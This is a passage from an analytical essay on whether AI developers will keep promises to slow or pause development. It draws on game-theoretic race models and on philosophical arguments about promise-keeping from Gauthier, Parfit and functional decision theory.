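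The size of *x* depends on what rivals would do if the developer kept its promise. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that if one player doesn't deploy a powerful AI system, the other will deploy one that is just as unsafe. A disaster would do both players the same harm whoever deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Suppose deployment costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe, and leaves the follower no share of the prize. Deploying first is then better than following if the prize exceeds 1.25. But if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 26.25. Between those values, a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster is ten times worse, the upper limit rises to about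 251 and the lower limit stays at 1.25.

A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has a negative *x*. Tan calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium". RogerDearnaley's imagined developer thought a good outcome was 20 percentage points more likely if it built powerful AI itself. Suppose it also believes that keeping its promise would let a rival win and that breaking it would prevent this. With *D* at 100, breaking the promise is worth an extra 18 in today's terms, twice the value of all later dealings, even if there is no prize. Fear of disaster can therefore make a conscientious developer less likely to keep a promise to wait.

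*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms can race at an expected loss. In the paper's model, this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. With fewer firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them.

Tan's cancellation fails if keeping the promise leads the rival to wait too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. With a constant risk from being ahead of safety, joint pacing can last only if that risk is at least 5% a year.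 Between 5% and 10%, pacing and all-out racing are both equilibria. Above 10%, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The two models reach different conclusions about whether a worse disaster deters anyone because they make different assumptions about rivals. In Tan's model, the players are close to the finish, and each expects the other to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can match each other's restraint or racing, and neither ever gets so far ahead that the other's response stops mattering. A judge therefore needs evidence that rivals would also hold back before treating fear of disaster as a reason to expect a developer to keep its promise.

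Rivals also have to notice the restraint and believe in it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium has this outcome.

### Racing to the precipice

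The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leaves out future dealings. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

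A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

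| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk here, and so can more teams. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

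The modellers were surprised to find that the race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they have some information. A team that knows how close its rival is can see when it needs to cut corners to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skimping on safety matters a great deal, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

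This seems to count against the inspections in Step 2, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes a joint pause harder to sustain. Suppose safety advances at half speed and rivals see a firm's progress only after six months. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and its rival can start racing too but cannot take the lead back. With the profit figures above, the running example's discounting and a disaster risk of 5.5% a year, joint pacing survives a delay of up to just under two years, but at a risk of exactly 5% it survives no delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an embedded evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress. Knowing a rival's capability can tempt a developer to race,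 but detecting a breach early also gives others time to respond.

### Promises made during a race

The Anh Han and colleagues added promises to a race of this kind. In their baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers advance through a series of steps towards a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development may end in a setback that wipes out the developer's gains but harms nobody else.

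In the model, if unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the prize is close, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below about 33%, everyone does better on average if developers take that risk. Above about 78%, safe development prevails without intervention. Between those levels, everyone would do better if all developers were safe, but unsafe development still prevails.

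*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers who can promise each other to be safe before they start. Some refuse and openly take risks, and some promise and cheat. Others promise, keep their word if their partner promises too, and punish a partner that cheats. In the simulations, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Open risk-takers come to dominate where the risk is low, and promise-keepers who punish come to dominate in the lower part of the middle zone. The option to promise also makes unsafe development rarer in the middle zone than punishment alone does.

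These promises work even though the prize is 25 times everything the two developers can earn along the way, because punishment reduces a cheat's speed, and so its chance of winning, before the race is over. In the main example, a punished cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher only a little, from 1 to 0.7, the punisher can still overtake. If it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the punisher stops completely, and some cheats survive in the population. The race also lasts about 100 rounds, and partners see each unsafe move in time to respond. An AI developer that secretly broke a pledge in the last few months of a race would face no such punishment.

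People do not respond to risk quite as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a similar game for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. They had made no promises, so the experiment cannot show how far a pledge would have restrained them.

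*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about two states deciding whether to pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause for fear of disaster while the other races to catch up. A promise by the developer in second place therefore deserves closer scrutiny than the same promise by one with a clear lead.

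Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a race is due to the prize. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule. Removing the contest for the prize before the shared risk closes more than 90% of that gap, but the contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal. These numbers illustrate a scenario taken largely from the AI Futures Project and do not measure real companies, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed.

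Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so a signatory could comply fully and still race. If a single lab slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way to that pace, so a pledge about speed achieves much less when only one lab makes it.

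### Would one lead be decisive?

All these calculations depend on whether a developer can win a position in which others cannot punish it. Tan assumes that the first developer of AGI will dominate the second in every domain, partly because AGI could design better versions of itself. A head start usually matters less as rivals catch up, but one in automated research might grow.

In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates so sharply that even a short lead could matter. The second half of the progress takes only the last 3 of the 18 months, so a lab with a three-month lead would finish when its rival was only halfway. With a six-week lead, it would finish when its rival was about two thirds of the way there. But the rival would also finish six weeks later, unless the winner could stop it in that time. A developer that has the best AI for a few weeks is still far from being able to disable a competitor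 or defy a government. Anyone who argues that the lead would be decisive has to explain how the developer could gain that power in the time it has.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that American labs and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, where models that anyone can download were closing the gap. If followers can close gaps that easily, a developer that breaks its promise cannot count on keeping its lead either, so it may gain less from racing than it expects. Likewise, labs in Gan's model that immediately share every finding slow to the coordinated pace, because none of them can get ahead.

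It is less clear that governments would punish a winner. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that neither the race between companies nor the race between superpowers is meaningfully regulated, so the only constraints are financial and physical. Those constraints still give others power over a developer, which needs chips, electricity and money. A government can cut off the first two without passing an AI safety law. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for keeping the United States and China to an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. But a government might prefer to protect the winner, particularly if it saw the lead as its own.

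Employees could stop work before a lead became decisive. Axios reported that more than 1,200 staff at leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to support an international system for slowing development. It also reported that Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. As AI does more of the work, a developer loses less when its engineers leave, so staff may be least able to enforce a promise to stop when it matters most.

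A judge can estimate *w* by multiplying the probabilities of each step the breaker needs to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a breach wins the lead, a 20% chance that the developer can then turn the lead into lasting power before followers catch up, and a 30% chance that no government, supplier or group of staff stops it. Then *w* is 0.03, and breach is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 296. The second and third figures must each assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, because an AI system strong enough to defeat a rival might also make its owner hard for a government to stop. Treating the obstacles as independent would then make *w* too low.

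The developer acts on its own estimate of *w*, which may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worries about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A developer may break its promise because it believes a lead is decisive, even if it isn't.

### Signs that a promise has entered this zone

The clearest warning is a lead that grows by itself. A judge should ask how far the developer's internal models are ahead of those it has released, how much of its research is now done by AI, and whether its nearest rival is falling further behind. A one-year internal lead is more worrying than a one-year public lead because rivals may not know they need to respond. A close race is also dangerous, because a small breach could decide who gets ahead.

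A developer that no longer depends on others has less to fear from them. It might secure its own electricity and chips, replace researchers with AI, or stop selling its best models because it gains more from using them itself. Each step can have an ordinary commercial reason, but several together just before a burdensome promise falls due should raise a judge's estimate of *w*.

Leaders' statements are evidence too. Leaders may describe the race as having one winner, or claim that safety requires them to win it. They may also start to say that their promise applies only while rivals hold back. Such a condition can be reasonable, and a developer that states it in advance isn't breaking its word. But if the developer alone decides whether rivals have complied, it can release itself from the promise just when it is close to winning.

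Finally, a judge can work out how small *w* must be for the promise to hold. In the running example, if a developer's leaders think the prize is worth 1,000 years of trust, they expect to gain by breaking the promise once they put the chance of escape above 0.9%. Nobody can estimate the outcome of an unprecedented race to within one percentage point, so if the leaders talk about a prize that large, their interest in a good reputation is not enough reason to rely on the promise.

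## Step 5: Consider Gauthier's case for being a promise-keeper

A developer has little reputational reason to keep a promise when nobody would learn of the breach, when no later dealings remain, or when the breach might put it beyond punishment. In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) tries to show that keeping one's word can be rational even then. He takes up the question of Hobbes's Foole for self-interested parties who have made a fair agreement. His argument concerns a single prisoner's dilemma, with no later round in which anyone could punish a cheat.

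### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits it most. A constrained maximizer is disposed to do its part in a fair agreement if it expects the other party to do the same, even when cheating would benefit it more. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes constrained maximization as choosing one's part of a joint strategy, given enough assurance that the others will choose theirs.

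Because of that proviso, a constrained maximizer is not easy to exploit. In the running example, it performs only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to perform too. If it would lose 8 by being cheated, it needs to be about 89% confident that its partner will perform.

A developer that keeps its promises only to protect later business is still a straightforward maximizer, even if it plans far ahead. It would break its promise in the last round, whereas a constrained maximizer would keep a promise to another constrained maximizer. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) quotes Gauthier's insistence that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

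Gauthier argues that a self-interested agent has reason to want such a disposition because people who recognise a straightforward maximizer refuse to cooperate with it. The penalty therefore comes before the agreement, rather than after a breach as it does with reputation. If everyone could recognise everyone else's disposition perfectly, two constrained maximizers would each get 1 and a straightforward maximizer would always get 0. If nobody could recognise anyone's disposition, a straightforward maximizer could enter the same agreements as a constrained one and cheat.

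Gauthier assumes something in between, which he calls translucency, meaning that others can identify an agent's disposition fairly accurately but not with certainty. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) writes in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Gauthier introduced the idea after the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that an earlier version of the argument treated people as transparent.

### How readable agents have to be

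Suppose an agent gets 1 if it exploits its partner, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if its partner exploits it. Multiplying these numbers by three and subtracting 1 gives the running example's payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so this is the same game on a different scale.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *m* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *e*, which stood for enmity in Step 4, now be the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one it meets. Nobody cooperates in any other meeting.

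A constrained maximizer starts from 1/3, gains another 1/3 when it cooperates with its own kind, and loses 1/3 when a cheat exploits it. Its expected payoff is

1/3 + *rm*/3 − (1 − *r*)*e*/3.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 when it exploits someone, so its expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*re*/3.

The first is larger when *rm* > *e*(1 + *r*), or equivalently when

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*r*.

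If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must therefore be more than three times as likely to cooperate when they meet one another as to be exploited when they meet a cheat. If only a tenth are, they must be more than 11 times as likely. The rarer constrained maximizers are, the better they have to be at telling one another from cheats. Uzan-Milofsky reports the same relationship from the book, which calls the chance of cooperating *p* and the chance of being exploited *q*.

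Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. With the running example's payoffs, constrained maximizers average 0.30 and straightforward maximizers 0.20 if each kind makes up half the population. If only a fifth are constrained, they average 0 and the others 0.08. Constrained maximizers do better once they make up more than a third of the population.

The condition also depends on how much there is to gain by exploiting a partner. If exploitation brings an extra *g* instead of 1, and the other payoffs of the running example stay the same, constraint is advantageous when *m*/*e* > *g* + 1/*r*.

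| Temptation (*g*) | Ratio needed if 90% are constrained | If 50% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5 | 13 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 11 | 19 |
| 100 | 101.1 | 102 | 110 |

This condition includes neither the discount factor nor the chance of detecting a breach, so the argument can apply to a hidden breach or a last dealing. But a very large prize is still a problem, as in Step 4. If a successful breach is worth an extra 100, then even if promise-keepers always recognise one another, an agent does better as a promise-keeper only if cheats are misread in fewer than one in a hundred of their meetings with promise-keepers.

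### Parfit: a useful disposition can recommend a foolish act

The calculation compares dispositions, but an agent deciding whether to keep a particular promise is comparing acts, and in a single encounter it still gets more by breaking the promise. Gauthier connects the two by holding that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit (2001) rejects this step in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepting that becoming trustworthy could be in someone's interest but denying that this makes it rational to keep a promise at a loss.

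Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other a slave. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, which makes threatening them pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless given a coconut. The threatened person had good reason to acquire the disposition, so Gauthier's early view implies that it is rational to refuse and die, a conclusion he once accepted.

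Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made its life go better. Parfit changes the story so that it meets this requirement. The disposition saved the islander's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed. On Gauthier's revised view, refusing to hand over the coconut would still be rational, even though handing it over would soon bring freedom. Parfit suggests that Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is making one's life go better.

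That version saves the islander but weakens the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps an agent while negotiating, but by the time it has to keep its promise, the other side may already have done its part, and the agent might gain by losing the disposition just long enough to cheat. Parfit allows one exception, for an agent that is negotiating a new agreement when the old one falls due.

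AI developers are often in that position, since they are always recruiting and dealing with governments. Suppose a developer secretly breaks a pledge, and its next partners can't detect the breach but can tell that its leaders have become people who would break one. The developer could then lose the next agreement, so Gauthier's argument gives it a reason to stay honest that a reputation based on known conduct does not. The exception does not apply to a developer's last agreement.

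Gauthier also replies that an agent might be unable to form an intention it thought irrational to carry out. A company whose leaders privately think it foolish to keep a promise that hurts the company may find it hard to promise sincerely. Parfit answers that this might make it useful to believe Gauthier's theory, but the usefulness of a belief is no evidence that it is true.

An outsider predicting what a developer will do doesn't need to settle all of this dispute. Parfit and Gauthier both think that an agent should become trustworthy if it can and would benefit from doing so. They disagree about whether to call the resulting act rational. That disagreement affects the prediction only if the leaders come to think as Parfit does after promising, and can still change their minds.

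### A mechanism or a preference?

Whether they could change their minds depends on what the disposition consists of. MacIntosh finds two accounts of it in Gauthier's book. In the first, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants at the time. This explains why others can rely on the agent. But once the others have cooperated, the agent would be better off without the mechanism and has good reason to escape it, and if it can't, its cooperation is hardly voluntary.

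On the other account, the agent comes to value cooperating with similar partners for its own sake. It then keeps its promise voluntarily, because that is what it now most wants to do. MacIntosh thinks this account fits the book better, although it means the agent isn't really constraining itself. In the running example, an agent that puts a value of more than 1 on keeping its word prefers to keep it, so it is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

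For a company, a mechanism might be a rule that its leaders cannot change without an outsider's consent, and a preference might be its board's willingness to lose a market rather than cheat. An outsider should look for different weaknesses in each, because a rule may leave a way out, and a large enough temptation can overcome a preference, just as it can outweigh the value of future dealings (Step 1).

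### Binmore: the game has no such move

Binmore rejects the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions, which game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that any newspaper is full of accounts of successful deceit. Gauthier's argument requires only translucency, but even that is demanding. If cheats deceive a third of the promise-keepers they meet, promise-keepers do no better than cheats in an evenly divided population, however well they recognise one another. Gauthier expects people to get better at reading others because they benefit from it. But cheats also benefit from getting better at disguise, so it is unclear which skill would improve faster.

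Binmore and other game theorists also object to letting agents choose a disposition. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player can only keep its promise or break it. A player that can first bind itself to a way of choosing has an extra move. Gauthier would then have shown that people who can bind themselves should do so, which nobody disputes, and the original problem would remain for everyone who can't.

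Sugden defends Gauthier against the charge that his theory contradicts game theory. On Sugden's reading, the payoffs represent what each player would choose when deciding alone. They don't determine by definition what a rational player does in a game, so the claim that rational players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is coherent, whether or not it is true. Gauthier also used the choice of a disposition as a device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition serve the agent's interests, and didn't mean it literally.

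This reply answers the charge that the theory is inconsistent, but Binmore's point still matters in practice. If a developer is tempted to break a commitment when it comes due, it isn't helped by the fact that a different disposition would have served it better. It must actually have that disposition, and something must prevent it from reconsidering.

### Franssen: where do the other promise-keepers come from?

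The derivation treated *r* as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's result therefore covers only a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. In a population of rational actors, everyone chooses a disposition at once, and *r* depends on what they all choose.

With *m* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.2, they could all settle on either disposition. If everyone else is a straightforward maximizer, a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and occasionally gets cheated, so it would do better to become straightforward. If everyone else is constrained, a lone straightforward maximizer averages 0.4 while the others average 0.8, so it would do better to become constrained. Rationality alone doesn't determine which population will form. The repeated games in Step 1 have the same problem, because both trust and universal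 distrust can last in them.

Gauthier admits that in a world of Fooles "it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". Sugden takes him to be giving practical advice for the world as it is, where Gauthier thinks enough people are already reasonably just. The advice would become better as more people followed it, and everyone would gain if everyone did. Whether the advice is good therefore depends on how many people are reasonably just, and there may be enough among neighbours but too few among companies in a race. For a developer with four rivals, one of them a promise-keeper, *r* is a quarter and the ratio must exceed 5.

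An agreement among several parties raises a further difficulty, because a constrained maximizer can't always refuse to cooperate with only the cheats. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of Olympic athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one competitor of planning to cheat can't take drugs against that competitor while staying clean towards the honest ones. The athlete also expects the others to have the same suspicions, so the whole agreement may collapse.

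A joint pause works the same way, since a developer either trains its next model or doesn't. Suppose the developer has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. The chance that all four will do so is only 41%. If a single breach makes pausing a loss of 1, even a constrained maximizer will decline to pause. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume a group of mostly honest developers will keep a joint promise.

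### Resolute choice and Gauthier's later view

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different way to reach Gauthier's conclusion. In his theory of resolute choice, an agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was the best plan, without recalculating at each step.

Suppose a rival will pause this year if it expects a developer to pause next year. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both pause and 0 if neither does. McClennen contrasts three kinds of agent.

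- A myopic developer means to pause next year but will change its mind once the rival has paused. If the rival can tell, it never pauses, and both get 0.
- A sophisticated developer foresees that it would break its word, so it doesn't give it. Both get 0.
- A resolute developer promises and performs. If the rival can tell, both get 1.

The resolute developer does better by its own standards without needing a compulsion or a new preference for honesty, but the rival must know that it is resolute. Parfit's objection also applies again, because once the rival has paused, the developer would gain 1 by dropping the plan. McClennen holds that an agent that abandons its plans whenever it would gain by doing so is the one that chooses badly, since it keeps ending up with less. Step 6 considers an argument from decision theory about Parfit's hitchhiker, a choice with similar timing.

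Gauthier later moved toward McClennen's view. Uzan-Milofsky reports that by 1993 Gauthier had given up several key points of the book, though he still believed such a theory was possible. He came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of cooperation should solve an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt in Step 1. He also wrote less about maximizing utility and more about intentions, plans and trust. In 2013 he set aside constrained maximization itself.

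Starting from an assurance game makes the problem easier, because a party that trusts the others is no longer tempted to cheat them. But it doesn't explain why a developer facing a real temptation would see its situation as an assurance game. Uzan-Milofsky argues more broadly that Gauthier's assumptions already contain his moral conclusions, because his rational agents put mutual advantage ahead of their own.

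During this period Gauthier also proposed a test for whether an agent should carry out a commitment, based on whether doing so would still leave it better off than if it had never made the commitment. The test separates promises from the threats in Parfit's story. A developer that keeps a mutual promise gets 1, compared with 0 if no one had promised, so it should keep the promise even though it would get 2 by cheating. An agent that carries out a ruinous threat usually ends up worse off than if it had never made one, so it should back down.

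The same test excuses some breaches. Suppose that, without the agreement, the developer would have had a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100 in an open race, an expected value of 10. If keeping the promise now brings it less than 10, Gauthier's test no longer requires it to do so. Someone judging a promise made early in a race should therefore ask whether the developer would still sign it today, because if it wouldn't, even a developer that follows Gauthier's later view may consider itself released.

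### Why this would fall short of morality

Gauthier hoped to derive morality from self-interest. Some critics argue that even if constrained maximization is rational, it would not give us the morality he wanted.

Constraint benefits an agent only when its partners can detect a cheat and have something to offer. An agent therefore has no reason of this kind to deal honestly with people it can easily fool, or to spare those too weak to be useful to it, which could include animals, future generations and some people with severe disabilities. The argument also seems to give the wrong reason for decent behaviour. On this account, a self-interested person should refrain from beating up a stranger because being disposed to attack people would lose them valuable agreements, and the stranger's suffering matters only indirectly.

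Critics also point out that Gauthier's morality rests mainly on the agreement that rational people *would* have reached under fair conditions. Even if an agent should keep a bargain it made and gained from, it may ask why it should honour one it never made. There are countless imaginary bargains, and self-interest doesn't obviously favour Gauthier's over the others. This objection is weaker against an AI developer's explicit promise, which the developer actually made and others have relied on.

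The objection about power does apply to developers. A pledge to hold back a dangerous model protects people worldwide, most of whom have nothing to trade with the developer and cannot judge its character. Gauthier's argument gives the developer a reason to keep that pledge only if others whose cooperation it needs can judge its character and care how it treats the public.

### What the argument would need to apply to a company

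A company first needs a disposition that will last until the promise falls due. If there is a 20% chance each year that people without the disposition will take over, there is about a 51% chance that it will still govern a choice three years away. A change of leadership is much less likely to affect a promise to hold back a model next month.

Partners must also be able to tell whether a developer has the disposition before they commit themselves. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is consistent with a disposition to stop, but an insincere company could publish the same words. Better evidence would be an action that a straightforward maximizer would have reason to avoid, such as giving staff who favour a pause real control over training.

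Suppose partners recognise sincere developers 60% of the time and insincere developers exploit partners 30% of the time. The ratio is then 2, and constraint isn't worthwhile in the running example even if nearly every developer is sincere. If outside reviewers cut the exploitation rate to 10%, the ratio rises to 6, and constraint is worthwhile as long as more than a fifth of developers are sincere. These reviewers would have to study how the company makes decisions, whereas those in Step 2 looked for signs of a breach. Finding no past breach may reveal little about what the leaders would do if offered a much larger prize.

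Finally, partners must be willing to turn away a developer they distrust. Recruits can join another company, and a rival can decline to sign a joint pause, but a government that depends on a developer's models may deal with it anyway. If everyone would deal with an untrustworthy developer on the same terms as a trustworthy one, the developer loses nothing by being untrustworthy, even if everyone judges its character accurately.

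## Step 6: Consider the case from functional decision theory

Gauthier's agent has to acquire a disposition and keep it even when the agent would gain by dropping it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a theory meant to make this unnecessary. Few academic decision theorists accept it, but if it is right, a developer could recalculate at the last moment, with nobody watching, and still find a reason to keep its word.

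### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects of its possible acts and holds fixed everything those acts do not cause. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results, including the results wherever the same procedure runs or someone accurately predicts it.

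The two theories disagree about a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's, so defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

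Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the twins subjunctive dependence. Two calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent takes account of links like the shared sum but ignores links like the shared colour.

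In symbols, let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed, and do(…) the operation of setting something to a chosen value and working out what else changes. The agent picks the option that maximizes

- E[*V* | do(act), *x*] under causal decision theory, or
- E[*V* | do(output of the procedure given *x*)] under FDT.

In the FDT formula, changing the output of the agent's decision procedure also changes any accurate prediction of that output. The observation *x* appears only as an input to the procedure, so the agent does not treat what it has seen as fixed when it compares its options. It can therefore have a reason to keep a promise after it has received everything it was promised in return.

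### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a story that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a causal decision theorist gains nothing by paying the driver. If he knows this about himself, he cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave him in the desert. An agent who follows FDT reasons at the cash machine that the driver's decision depended on what the agent's decision procedure would output there. If it outputs "refuse", the driver would probably have left without him, so he pays.

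Suppose that the driver reads intentions correctly with probability *a*, that the agent's life is worth *L*, and that the payment costs *c*. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the lift if the driver is right, and can expect *a*(*L* − *c*). An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the lift only if she is wrong, and can expect (1 − *a*)*L*. Paying is the better policy when

*a* > *L*/(2*L* − *c*).

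With the figures in the story, a policy of paying is worth $989,010 and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000. Paying would still be better if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time. If the payment were half the value of the agent's life, the driver would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

The running example fits the case in which the developer gives something up by keeping its promise. The rival in Step 5 pauses this year only if it expects the developer to pause next year. Once the rival has paused, the developer gets 2 by breaking its promise and 1 by keeping it, so *L* is 2 and *c* is 1. More generally, if the developer gains *g* by breaking its promise, *L* is 1 + *g* and *c* is *g*, and the rival's accuracy must exceed (1 + *g*)/(2 + *g*) for keeping the promise to have the higher expected payoff.

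| Temptation (*g*) | Accuracy above which keeping is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 9 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

The condition doesn't include a discount factor or a probability of detection. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay even if he will never meet the driver again and nobody will hear what he did. If the theory is sound, its reason for keeping a commitment therefore still applies when a breach would stay hidden or the parties will never deal with each other again.

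Average accuracy can mislead, though. Suppose a rival trusts 90% of developers that would keep their promises and 50% of those that would not. If the two groups are equally large, the rival is right 70% of the time, which would be enough for a temptation of 1 if it were equally accurate about both groups. But here a promise-breaker can expect 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a promise-keeper only 0.9. In general, promise-keepers do better only if others trust them more than 1 + *g* times as often as promise-breakers.

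### When the theory permits a breach

FDT does not support honesty in every case. If the driver would rescue anyone who asked, the hitchhiker would have no reason of this kind to pay. Likewise, if engineers would have joined a developer whether or not they expected it to keep a safety pledge, the benefit of hiring them gives the developer no reason to keep the pledge.

The theory can also favour a promise with a hidden exception. Suppose there is a 10% chance that breaking the promise next year would bring the developer 100 instead of 2. Its rival can predict its policy perfectly and would lose 1 if cheated. If the developer plans to keep its promise except in that case, the rival still expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from pausing, so it pauses. The developer expects 10.9 from this policy, compared with 1 from always keeping its word. An FDT developer would therefore cheat if it could gain 100.

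The answer changes if the rival would lose more than 9 by being cheated in a decisive race. The rival would then refuse to pause for a developer whose policy included the exception, so the developer would do better by keeping its promise in every case. The theory therefore helps with the races in Step 4 only if rivals can foresee how a developer would respond to an extraordinary prize, and would refuse to deal because of it.

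### Players who can read each other's code

Prediction is easiest when each side can inspect the other's decision procedure. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyses games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the running example, two players who submit it cooperate in a single round and get 1 each. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 0. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

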